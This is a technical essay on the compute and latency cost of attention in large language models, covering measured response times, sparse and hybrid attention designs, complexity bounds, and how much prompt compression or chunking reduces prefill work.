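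The times correspond to 194 trillion FLOP/s for the shorter prompt and 204 trillion for the longer one, or 62 and 65 percent of the A100's 16-bit maximum. Attention's share of the FLOPs rises from 13 percent for the shorter prompt to 71 percent for the longer one, but the overall speed hardly changes, so attention was not much slower per FLOP than the weight matrices in this test. The A100's matrix units are only about a third as fast as the H100's, so exponentials slow it down less. On newer chips, and with weights at lower precision, the factor could be much higher than the formula predicts.

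Another result in the paper gives a rough estimate of attention's share of prefill time. FlexPrefill, a method that skips parts of attention, made attention 2.44 times faster at 128K tokens but the whole of prefill only 1.68 times faster. This would mean attention originally took 69 percent of the time, close to its 71 percent share of the FLOPs. The agreement may be partly luck, because the same calculation for the other methods in the paper gives higher shares, including one above 100 percent, which is impossible.

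Jo and colleagues repeated the test on an A6000, a slower chip, and measured times of 1.76 and 67.34 seconds, which differ by a factor of 38. The shorter time varied by about 20 percent between runs, which is enough to explain the difference from the prediction.

### Waiting times at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of layers, attention width or active parameters of their leading models, but outsiders can send the models prompts of different lengths and measure the time to first token. Epoch AI did this in 2026 for several GPT and Claude models, with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens.

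Each prompt began with the same 2,050 or so tokens, which the provider had already cached. After these came a 16-digit number unique to each request, then text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and an instruction to answer only "OK". The number prevented the provider from reusing earlier work on the rest of the prompt. Epoch AI included the cached opening because Claude's response times had varied much more without it, possibly because requests went to different groups of servers.

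The researchers turned reasoning off, so the first token belonged to the answer. They sent requests one at a time and mixed long and short prompts in random order, so that a busy hour would not affect only one length. For each model, they then fitted the curve

TTFT = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and TTFT is in seconds. The constant α covers delays that do not depend on length, β measures proportional growth, and γ measures the curvature that full attention should produce. The table gives the main fits, with 95 percent intervals for γ from a separate fitting method.

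| Model | α | β | γ | Interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

For the three GPT models, waiting time clearly curves upward as prompts get longer. With Terra, an extra 10,000 tokens adds 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to a prompt of one million. With Sonnet 5, it adds 0.13 seconds in both cases. Epoch AI also fitted the data for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models using two other methods that allow for occasional delays from busy servers, and the curves had similar shapes.

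Terra's waiting time curves upward as prompts get longer, but according to the fits, Terra still responds sooner than Sonnet 5 to all prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens. The curve would matter more for much longer prompts. If the fits held at 10 million tokens, which no one has tested, another 10,000 tokens would add 1.66 seconds for Terra and still only 0.13 seconds for Sonnet 5.

Opus 5's times are consistent with a straight line, but they are so noisy that the interval for γ also includes Terra's value of 8.03.

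### What response times reveal about a model

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic made very different design choices for handling long prompts. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is fairly good. Even at the top of its interval, the squared term would account for only about one second of the 12 seconds that a 900,000-token prompt takes. Full attention in every layer would normally take much more of that time, so Sonnet 5 probably uses a design that needs less compute in most or all of its layers. The measurements are not enough to identify which design.

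The GPT models may also use something that takes less compute than full attention in many layers. Dividing β by γ gives the prompt length at which the proportional and squared parts of the waiting time are equal, which is about 690,000 tokens for Terra. If the two parts ran at the same speed, a model with a width of 8,192 and full attention in all of its 80 layers would need about 450 billion active parameters for them to be equal at that length, more than four times as many as Kimi K3 uses. The estimate is uncertain because β also includes any other delay that grows in proportion to the prompt, such as uploading the text.

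How a provider runs its servers can also change the curve. The provider might assign more chips to longer prompts, which would flatten the curve without reducing the computation. Splitting prompts into chunks could make the curve steeper, because the chips have to reload the keys and values of earlier chunks for each new chunk, and the amount of data reloaded grows with the square of the prompt's length.

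Waiting time also depends on how the server schedules prompts. In an example adapted from Schreiber's article, four equal prompts arrive together, and each would take one second alone. If the server processes them together, all four users wait four seconds. If it processes them one after another, the users wait 2.5 seconds on average, although the total computation is the same.

Epoch AI's comparison of two later OpenAI models shows how hard such results are to interpret. The coefficient on the squared term is 11.70 for GPT-6 Sol and 59 percent lower, at 4.77, for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model takes about a second longer to respond at 50,000 tokens (2.34 seconds instead of 1.32) but is faster at 850,000 tokens (15.14 seconds instead of 17.43). The fitted curves cross at roughly 550,000 tokens. Several explanations fit these response times. OpenAI may have replaced some of the model's full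 attention with a design that has higher fixed costs, or it may have changed the hardware or the way it divides long prompts among chips.

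## Attention designs that shrink the squared term

Many recent models skip most comparisons between tokens in some or all of their layers. This shrinks the second term of the prefill formula, 2Nn + 2Ldn², and leaves the first nearly unchanged. Shortening the prompt therefore saves a smaller fraction of the operations. Halving it removes almost three quarters of them when the squared term dominates, but only half when that term is negligible.

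### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent w tokens, including itself. Once the prompt is longer than w, nearly every token has exactly w pairs. A pair still takes 4d FLOPs per layer, so attention in the layer takes about

4dnw FLOPs

instead of 2dn². With a window of 2,560 tokens, a layer that processes the 100,000-token report computes about 253 million pairs instead of 5 billion, or one twentieth. Doubling the prompt only doubles this cost.

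The drawback is that a token cannot draw directly on anything outside its window. Stacking such layers lets information travel further, by up to one window per layer. However, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a successor to the DeepSeek-V4 models, cites evidence that the effective reach is much shorter than that maximum.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with 24 layers and about 0.5 billion parameters that differed only in the design of six attention layers. On RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and combine facts in long texts, the version with full attention scored 34.7 percent at 128K tokens, and the version with a 2,560-token window scored 3.0 percent. Another version also used about 2,560 earlier tokens per query but selected most of them by content, and it scored 32.2 percent. In this comparison,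 the choice of tokens mattered much more than their number.

### Hybrids

A hybrid model uses full attention in some layers and a design that needs less compute in the rest. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) uses two Qwen3.5 models, one with full attention in 8 of its 32 layers and the other in 10 of its 40. Kimi K3 also has full attention in about one layer in four.

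The other layers in Qwen3.5 use linear attention. Each head keeps one matrix of fixed size instead of a growing list of keys and values. For every token, the head multiplies the key by the value to produce a matrix of the same size, adds that to the stored matrix, and multiplies the query by the result. With heads of 128 numbers, the matrix has 16,384 entries, and updating and reading it takes about 65,500 FLOPs, the same as processing 128 pairs in ordinary attention. Practical versions use somewhat more compute because they also remove old content from the matrix.

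A fixed matrix cannot preserve every detail of a long text. Kobayashi and colleagues note that only the full-attention layers give a hybrid exact access to distant tokens.

If a fraction f of the layers has full attention, the squared term and the crossover length become

2fLdn² and n* = N/(fLd)

A hybrid design with full attention in only 20 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 80 layers would raise its crossover length fourfold, from 106,000 to about 423,000 tokens. For the 100,000-token report, attention's share of the FLOPs would fall from 49 to 19 percent, and total FLOPs would fall by just over a third. Attention FLOPs would still grow with the square of the prompt length, however, and at one million tokens they would make up 70 percent of the total.

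### Sparse attention and the cost of choosing

Sparse attention lets a token use distant parts of the prompt without processing all of them. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the k highest-scoring ones. The main attention takes about 4dnk FLOPs per layer, which grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

But the indexer has to find those k tokens, and in most current designs it scores every earlier token or every small group of tokens. It therefore processes n²/2 pairs, like full attention. Each pair is cheaper because the indexer uses fewer or shorter vectors and mixes no values. If i is the number of index heads multiplied by the numbers in each, a comparison takes 2i FLOPs, and the whole layer takes

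in² + 4dnk

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design used in MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model. The main attention has 64 query heads of 128 numbers each, which share four sets of keys and values. An indexer with one head for each set scores every earlier token, groups the tokens into blocks of 128, and gives each block the highest score of any token in it. The query heads that share a set then attend to the same 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the most recent block.

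Lai and colleagues report that this takes 28.4 times fewer attention FLOPs per token than full attention at one million tokens. That figure implies index vectors of 128 numbers, so i = 4 × 128 = 512. The table gives the average FLOPs per token in one layer during prefill, in millions.

| Input tokens | Full attention | Indexer | Main sparse attention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 537 | 17 | 67 | 6.4 times |
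| 128K | 2,147 | 67 | 67 | 16 times |
| 1M | 17,180 | 537 | 67 | 28.4 times |

At one million tokens, the indexer accounts for 89 percent of the remaining attention FLOPs. The reduction cannot exceed 32 times at any prompt length, because 32 is the ratio of the two squared terms, 2dn² and in².

Lai and colleagues tested the design in a model with 41 layers and about 6 billion active parameters. With full attention, the squared term in such a model equals the weight-matrix term at a crossover length of 18,000 tokens. The sparse design raises that length to about 570,000 tokens. By the formula, prefill for a one-million-token prompt takes about 19 times fewer FLOPs in total than with full attention.

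The sparse design loses little quality in their tests. They trained one version with full attention throughout and converted another to sparse attention late in training. After further training on long texts, the converted version scored 72.1 percent on RULER at 128K tokens, compared with 72.0 percent for the full-attention version. On HELMET, another long-text benchmark, the converted version scored 45.9 and the full-attention version scored 46.5.

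### Searching a tree instead of a list

In extremely long prompts, the indexer takes up most of the attention layer's time. Kubicek and colleagues timed one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that already uses sparse attention, as it processed the last 32,768 tokens of a 10-million-token prompt on one H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory). The indexer took 98 percent of the time. If the indexer had taken no time, the layer would have run 58 times faster.

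This happened even though GLM-5.3-Flash combines every four keys into one before scoring them. Other models score large blocks first and then only the tokens in the best blocks, or reuse one layer's selection in the next few layers. Kubicek and colleagues point out that each of these methods reduces the indexer's compute only by a constant factor.

Latent Sparse Attention, their alternative, groups tokens with similar keys into clusters. The version with a tree search works as follows:

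1. Convert each key into a short vector of 64 numbers, and add up the vectors of every four consecutive tokens.
2. In each stretch of 512 tokens, merge the most similar sums until 64 clusters remain, with about eight tokens each. Store the average direction of each cluster, called its centroid.
3. Combine about four similar clusters into a larger one, and repeat this to build the higher levels of a tree.
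4. For each query, score the centroids at the top of the tree and keep the best 2,048. Then score only the clusters inside those, and continue down to the bottom.
5. Attend to 4,096 tokens from the best clusters, along with the first four tokens of the prompt and the most recent 512.

At each level, a query scores roughly 8,000 centroids, plus some recent clusters not yet in the tree. Making the prompt four times longer adds one level. The work per query therefore grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and total prefill work grows as T log T, where T is the number of tokens (n in the other formulas). At 10 million tokens, a query scores a few tens of thousands of centroids instead of all 1.25 million.

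The paper's main results come from a simpler version with a "flat" search, in which every query scores all the centroids at the lowest level. Its cost is still quadratic, but with a much smaller constant. At 10 million tokens, prefill in one attention layer is 22.7 times faster than with the original sparse attention of GLM-5.3-Flash, and 72.4 times faster than with full attention in Qwen3.8-27B. Kubicek and colleagues predict that the tree search will be faster than the flat search in prefill only beyond 10 million tokens.

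The tree search was also less accurate in one of the two models. At 10 million tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8 percent on RULER with the tree and 66.8 percent with the flat search. A tree search can discard a large cluster whose centroid matches the query poorly, even if the cluster contains a relevant token. The flat search stayed within 3 points of the original sparse attention up to one million tokens and trailed it by up to 8 points between 2 and 5 million.

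The attention design strongly affects how the whole model's time to first token grows with prompt length. Each row gives that time on eight H200s. The times for Latent Sparse Attention are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

| Model and attention design | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, full attention | 65 s | 4,582 s | 70 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, original sparse attention | 18 s | 452 s | 25 times |
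| Qwen3.8-27B, Latent Sparse Attention (flat) | 43 s | 498 s | 12 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Latent Sparse Attention (flat) | 17 s | 202 s | 12 times |

Cutting a 10-million-token prompt to one million would therefore shorten the wait by a factor of 70 with full attention, but by a factor of only 12 with Latent Sparse Attention. The choice of design makes less difference at more common lengths. At 512K tokens, the flat search made Qwen3.8-27B only 3 percent faster, and the tree made it 4 percent slower.

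### Why the time saved is smaller than the FLOPs saved

MiniMax's design reduces attention FLOPs by a factor of 28.4 at one million tokens, but Lai and colleagues measured speed-ups of only 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decoding. They attribute the gap to selecting blocks, gathering the queries that attend to each block, and spreading uneven work across the chip. Sparse attention also reads memory less regularly than full attention.

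Moving data is a problem because neighbouring queries may need different blocks. Loading the selected blocks separately for each query would give an arithmetic intensity of only 16 FLOPs per byte. MiniMax's program instead loads a block once and gathers all the queries that selected it, which raises the intensity to about 85, still well below the H100's threshold of 295.

Comparing an attention layer with a whole model reveals another part of the gap. Kobayashi and colleagues add sparse attention to the Qwen3.5 models without any training. Their method, Coarse Semantic Blocks, groups keys into clusters of about 2,048 similar tokens from anywhere in the prompt. For each query, it selects clusters until they contain one sixteenth of the prompt's tokens.

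The cost is still quadratic because the numbers of clusters and selected tokens both grow with the prompt. A fixed budget of n/16 tokens per query reduces the number of pairs by a factor of about 8 at best, rather than 16, because the average query under full attention has only half the prompt before it. The method also keeps full attention for roughly the first quarter of the prompt, where selection would save little. Together, these settings reduce the number of pairs at 512K tokens by a factor of slightly less than 6.

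The measured speedup shrinks as more of the model's computation is included. The attention computation itself runs about 5 times faster at 512K tokens. The full-attention layers run 3.9 to 4.3 times faster when the time to build the clusters, select them and merge the results is counted. Prefill for the whole model is 2.3 to 2.4 times faster at 512K tokens and 2.9 to 3.0 times faster at one million.

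In the 4-billion-parameter model at 512K tokens, the parts that the method leaves unchanged take about half of the remaining prefill time, so they must have taken about 21 percent of the original time and attention the other 79 percent. The FLOP formula gives a similar share for attention, 81 percent, since the model has eight full-attention layers with a width of 4,096 and therefore a crossover length of about 122,000 tokens. Even if attention took no time, the whole model's prefill would be less than five times faster.

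The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters kept its accuracy on five RULER tasks, scoring 73.9 percent at one million tokens compared with 73.2 percent for full attention. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 63.2 to 55.2 percent, mostly because it more often failed to find one item among many similar ones.

### Compressed attention in the DeepSeek-V4 family

The DeepSeek-V4 models shorten the list of keys and values before attention begins. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, they alternate between two kinds of layer.

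Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every m tokens into one entry. An indexer scores all the merged entries, and the main attention uses the best k of them. The formula becomes

in²/m + 4dnk

Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens, m′, into each entry. This makes the list short enough for every query to attend to all of it without an indexer, which takes about 2dn²/m′ FLOPs. A query cannot use the merged entry that contains its own token, because that entry could include information from later tokens. Partly for this reason, both kinds of layer also have a sliding window over the most recent uncompressed tokens.

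Both formulas still have a squared term, divided by m or m′. At a context of one million tokens, the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses 27 percent as many FLOPs per generated token as DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier model that already used sparse attention. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 10 percent. These percentages compare whole models with different numbers of active parameters, so attention explains only part of the difference.

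DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing work between layers. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's merged entries but make their own selection, while others reuse the selection too. In the upper half of the model, the first indexer scans the entire context, makes its own selection, and also chooses a pool of positions (16,384, for example). Later indexers search only this pool, so their compute per token stops growing with the context length.

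As a result, decoding FLOPs per token rise by only a quarter when the context grows from 4K to one million tokens. This figure weights operations by numerical precision, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one and a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. DeepSeek's indexers use 4-bit numbers, so an unweighted count would probably show a steeper rise. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that FLOPs per token grow considerably more over the same range in the model's predecessor, V4-Flash.

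If prefill had the same cost profile, the part that grows with context would make up only about a ninth of the FLOPs for a million-token prompt. Response time would then grow almost linearly with prompt length, as Epoch AI measured for Claude Sonnet 5. The real curve may be steeper, because the shared pool helps only in the upper half of the model, and most prompt tokens skip that half.

The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers compute their merged entries directly from the output of the lower 20, so prefill has to run only the last few prompt tokens through the upper layers. Skipping the upper layers for the other tokens also reduces the formula's linear term, because the model uses 8 billion active parameters per token in prefill, compared with 16 billion in decoding. This nearly halves the work of prefill at any prompt length, whereas sparse attention mainly helps with long prompts.

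### Is the square necessary?

These designs all change what attention computes by skipping or merging tokens. Computer scientists have also studied whether an algorithm could compute full attention, or a very close approximation, in far fewer than n² steps.

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that self-attention can't be computed in less than quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) showed that whether attention can be approximated faster depends on the size of the numbers in the queries, keys and values. For an input of n tokens and heads whose dimension grows in proportion to log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in almost linear time if those numbers stay well below the square root of log n. If they reach that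 size, SETH rules out any such algorithm whose time grows as n raised to a power below 2.

SETH concerns deciding whether some assignment of true or false to variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each clause lists conditions on the variables, at least one of which must hold. Trying all assignments of v variables takes about 2^v steps. SETH states that, if clauses may be long enough, no algorithm can solve the problem in substantially fewer steps, such as 2^(0.95v).

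A simplified argument connects this problem with attention:

1. Split the variables into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible assignments. Turn each half-assignment into a vector with one number per clause: 0 if it satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
2. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula if their vectors never have a 1 in the same place. Multiplying such vectors number by number and adding up the products gives zero, which makes them orthogonal.
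3. Use the vectors from one half as keys and those from the other as queries, scaled so that orthogonal pairs score 0 and all other pairs have a very negative score. Add an extra key whose score is always halfway between. Give the extra key a value of 0 and all other keys a value of 1.

The output for a query is then close to 1 if the query has an orthogonal partner and close to 0 otherwise. The number of tokens n is about 2^(v/2), so an algorithm that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which would contradict SETH.

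In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH with an algorithm that solves the problem for any fixed clause length in far fewer than 2^(0.95v) steps, once v is large enough. But Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the statements researchers derived from SETH may still be true, including the claim that finding orthogonal vectors takes nearly n² steps. The proofs about attention still correctly show what would follow if SETH were true, but they no longer give a reason to believe the conclusion.

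The refutation does not provide a faster way to compute attention either, because the argument above only turns a fast attention algorithm into a fast satisfiability algorithm, not the reverse. The new satisfiability algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

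A quadratic bound still has some support. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a version of the hypothesis with no limit on clause length is still open. The three steps above work for clauses of any length, so they also apply to this version. If this version is true, no algorithm can compute attention in n^1.9 steps multiplied by a fixed power of the head dimension.

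This bound is weaker than the original ones because the vectors need one number per clause, which can make the heads very wide. The bounds based on SETH also applied to narrow heads, because a method called sparsification rewrites a formula as a collection of formulas with few clauses. Brunner and colleagues write that no suitable method exists for clauses of unlimited length. Real heads are narrow, with 128 or 256 numbers however long the prompt is, so the remaining hypothesis implies little about them. SETH was a main reason to believe that finding orthogonal vectors is hard even when they are short, so assuming this without SETH has less support.

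Other assumptions are less helpful. Brunner and colleagues recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990, which preserves many results in other areas with slightly weaker exponents. But it does not imply a quadratic bound for attention, because it rules out only much faster algorithms and would allow one that takes 2^(0.95v) steps. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another assumption, about finding fully connected groups in networks whose links can join more than two points.

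*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) gives a more secure proof for orthogonal vectors, one that needs no such assumption, but it covers only circuits whose number of successive steps does not grow with the input. The paper describes unconditional bounds for general computers as far beyond current techniques.

Even a proven quadratic bound would not rule out the tree search in Latent Sparse Attention. The bounds apply to algorithms that must be accurate for every possible set of queries and keys, including sets designed to hide a single matching pair among billions. A trained model's queries and keys have far more regular patterns, which a tree search can use if missing an occasional token is acceptable.

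## What a shorter input does to the total count

Suppose a tool cuts the 100,000-token report to 25,000 tokens before the model processes it, so r = 4. In the prefill formula, 2Nn + 2Ldn², the weight-matrix part falls by a factor of 4 and the attention part by 4², or 16. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weight-matrix part drops from 13.9 to 3.5 quadrillion FLOPs and the attention part from 13.1 to 0.8 quadrillion. Total prefill drops from 27.0 to 4.3 quadrillion FLOPs, a factor of 6.3. These totals leave out the tool's own computation, which can be considerable.

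### Between r and r²

The FLOPs in prefill are proportional to n(n* + n), where n* is the crossover length. Dividing this by the same expression for the shorter prompt, (n/r)(n* + n/r), gives the factor by which prefill falls:

r²(n* + n)/(r·n* + n)

The factor is close to r if the prompt is much shorter than n*, and approaches r² only if even the compressed prompt is much longer than n*. The table gives the factor for r = 4, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for the hybrid version from the previous section, which has full attention in only 20 of its 80 layers.

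| Original prompt | Compressed prompt | Full attention in all layers | Full attention in 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 128,000 | 32,000 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

Raising r for a given prompt doesn't bring the reduction factor closer to r². Compressing the report by a factor of 20 reduces prefill FLOPs by a factor of 37, far less than r² = 400. At 5,000 tokens, attention takes so few FLOPs that almost all of the remaining FLOPs come from the weight matrices, and those have fallen only by a factor of 20. The reduction factor cannot exceed r(1 + n/n*), which is 1.95r for the report.

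Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the same range in *REFRAG* for a method that replaces every k tokens with one vector: up to k times faster for short prompts and up to k² times faster for long ones. With k = 16, 16,384 tokens and vectors computed in advance, they measured a time to first token 16.5 times shorter. The formula predicts about 21 times for a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, which they used in their experiments. Some of the gap probably comes from delays that don't depend on the prompt's length.

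The ratio r refers to the whole prompt, including any parts that have to stay intact. This matters for agents, models that work through a task by repeatedly calling programs such as a search tool or a code editor. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes test sessions that all begin with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions. If a 100,000-token prompt contained such a block and only the other 83,000 tokens shrank by a factor of four, 37,750 tokens would remain. The overall ratio would be 2.6 instead of 4, and prefill compute would fall by a factor of 3.8 instead of 6.3.

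### Adding the output

With a KV cache, writing a token takes about as many FLOPs as reading one at the same position. A whole request therefore takes about as many as prefill for a prompt of n + m tokens. (The exact length is n + m − 1, because the model never has to process the last token it writes.) Compression shortens only the input, so the factor for the whole request is

(n + m)(n* + n + m) / [(n/r + m)(n* + n/r + m)]

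The table applies this to the 100,000-token report with r = 4. FLOPs are in quadrillions.

| Output tokens | FLOPs with the full prompt | FLOPs with the compressed prompt | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.0 | 4.3 | 6.25 |
| 20,000 | 35.5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 80.1 | 37.8 | 2.1 |

An answer of 200 tokens hardly changes the result. With 100,000 output tokens, which a model might produce if it reasons at length, compression saves only about half of the FLOPs. Even deleting the entire prompt would reduce the total by no more than a factor of 3.

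The number of FLOPs saved still grows with the output, from 22.7 quadrillion in the first row to 42.3 quadrillion in the last, because each output token has 75,000 fewer tokens to attend to. The factor falls because the rest of the work grows faster.

Whether an output is short enough to ignore depends more on the length of the compressed prompt than on that of the original. For prompts well below n*, the whole request keeps at least 90 percent of prefill's reduction factor if the output is no longer than one ninth of the compressed prompt. At r = 4, the limit rises to about 15 percent of the compressed prompt, or 4 percent of the original. For prompts far above n*, the limit is about half as high. For the report, the limit is about 3,500 output tokens.

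In some models, an output token takes more FLOPs than an input token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses twice as many active parameters in decoding as in prefill. Kimi K2.6 uses its condensed keys and values during decoding without expanding them, which Epoch AI estimates raises the attention FLOPs per token by a factor of three to four. After a 128,000-token prompt, each output token of K2.6 then takes as many FLOPs as five or six average input tokens. Most of those FLOPs are in attention, so a shorter prompt also reduces the FLOPs per output token.

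### Input and output lengths in practice

Most requests have far more input than output. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyzed all 6.12 billion requests that a platform for mostly open models handled between April 2025 and April 2026. The requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens, an average of about 5,850 and 412 per request. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found similar averages of more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens in late 2025.

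On OpenRouter, the average output nearly tripled from about 150 tokens, while the average prompt grew fourfold. But Nixon and colleagues found that the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year they studied. The two studies cover different platforms and periods, and a few very long answers can raise an average without changing the median. In both, the typical output is still much shorter than the input.

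Agent requests have the highest ratio of input to output. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests to a large agent platform and found a median of 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. Only one request in ten had an output longer than about 1,230 tokens. *CacheWise* (2026) finds that the ratio of input to output is about 21 times as high for coding agents as for chatbots if the server has to reprocess the whole conversation at each turn.

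For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The median call to the model had about 120,000 input tokens and produced only 214 output tokens, including the reasoning that the researchers had expected to make outputs long. An agent stops writing whenever it needs to open a file or run a command, and the result comes back as input to the next call. A single instruction from a developer led to 8.8 calls on average, so the reasoning was spread over many short outputs. Over all sessions, the models processed 54.9 billion input tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of almost 300 to 1.

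Reasoning makes outputs long when the model works on a hard question in one go. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) examines 100,000 samples from Natural Reasoning, Meta's dataset of questions and worked answers. In this sample, 45 percent of the responses have more than 5,000 tokens, while 77 percent of the prompts have only 50 to 150, which leaves almost nothing in them to compress.

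The next table applies the formula for the 70-billion-parameter model to these lengths, with r = 4. It also includes a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, which Epoch AI describes as a common size in performance benchmarks.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Factor for prefill | Factor for the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, median (Zhu and colleagues) | 120,000 | 214 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
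| Agent platform, median (Zheng and colleagues) | 70,026 | 188 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Open-model platform, average (Nixon and colleagues) | 5,850 | 412 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Common benchmark size (Epoch AI) | 8,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning question (*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*) | 150 | 5,000 | 4.0 | 1.02 |

The agent rows are for a server that processes the whole prompt from scratch. But the server has usually cached most of the prompt during earlier calls, so shortening the prompt saves much less prefill compute.

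A platform's average also hides large differences between models. Nixon and colleagues found that requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had relatively long outputs, while those to MiniMax-M2.5, which people use heavily for coding and agents, had long inputs and short outputs. In these datasets, coding and other agent tasks have the longest prompts and also short outputs, so compressing their prompts tends to save a larger share of FLOPs than it does for other workloads.

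Developers and automated programs account for much of the traffic in these datasets, so people who use consumer chat apps may send quite different requests.

### From FLOPs to seconds

The table makes the same comparison in seconds, using curves that Epoch AI fitted to the response times it measured for GPT and Claude models. It shows the predicted time to first token before and after cutting an 800,000-token prompt to 200,000. For the Claude models, the table uses straight-line fits because the measurements showed no clear curvature.

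| Model | 800,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Factor | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.2 s | 2.1 s | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.5 s | 3.3 s | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 s | 6.0 s | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.8 s | 3.1 s | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.0 s | 6.0 s | 3.2 | 13.1 |

Cutting a prompt to a quarter of its length always reduces prefill FLOPs at least fourfold. The wait for Sonnet 5 falls by less than that because about 0.49 seconds of it don't depend on the prompt's length. The rest falls exactly fourfold, from 10.35 to 2.59 seconds.

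The GPT models also have a fixed part in their wait, but at these lengths the squared term raises the factor by more than the fixed part lowers it. For Astra, the two effects nearly cancel. Without its fixed 1.48 seconds, its wait would fall by a factor of 5.2. A larger factor doesn't necessarily mean that users save more time. Terra's factor is much larger than Sonnet's, but users save almost the same number of seconds with both.

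The fixed part makes up a larger share of the wait for shorter prompts. Cutting 200,000 tokens to 50,000 reduces the predicted wait by a factor of only 2.2 for Terra and 2.7 for Sonnet 5. At 50,000 tokens, Terra's fixed part accounts for about two thirds of the remaining 0.95 seconds. Epoch AI tested no prompts shorter than 50,000 tokens, so the fits are a poor guide to the wait after a tool cuts a prompt to a few thousand tokens.

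Compression saves less when a model handles long prompts better. According to the fitted times, cutting a prompt from 800,000 tokens to 200,000 makes the wait about 5 times shorter for GPT-6 Sol. The wait is only about 3.3 times shorter for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, which has a smaller squared term but a slower start.

### Dropping tokens or splitting the prompt

Without removing any text, a system can also save FLOPs by splitting the prompt into c chunks, processing each chunk independently, and joining the resulting KV caches. The question comes last and can attend to all of them.

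Ordinary chunked prefill removes no pairs, because each chunk still attends to all the earlier ones, as the formula in *QUOKA* (2026) shows. When a system processes the chunks independently, each has only about (n/c)²/2 pairs. Leaving out the short question at the end, the total for c chunks is

2Nn + 2Ldn²/c

Splitting the input into chunks doesn't change the weight-matrix part, because every token still passes through every layer. Splitting the report into four chunks reduces prefill from 27.0 to 17.1 quadrillion FLOPs, a factor of 1.6, compared with 6.3 for fourfold compression. Compression with r = c takes exactly 1/c of the FLOPs needed for splitting into c chunks, because it is the same work as processing only one chunk. Splitting cannot reduce prefill by more than a factor of 1 + n/n*, however many chunks there are. This limit is 1.95 for the report and 10.5 for a prompt of one million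 tokens.

Dropping tokens is better than splitting only if the model doesn't need the dropped tokens. Suppose the tool removes 75,000 tokens from the report, including the paragraph that answers the question. If the system notices and starts again with the full prompt, prefill takes about 31 quadrillion FLOPs in total, more than it would have taken without compression. If the system doesn't notice, the user may get a wrong answer. Splitting would have kept the paragraph in the cache.

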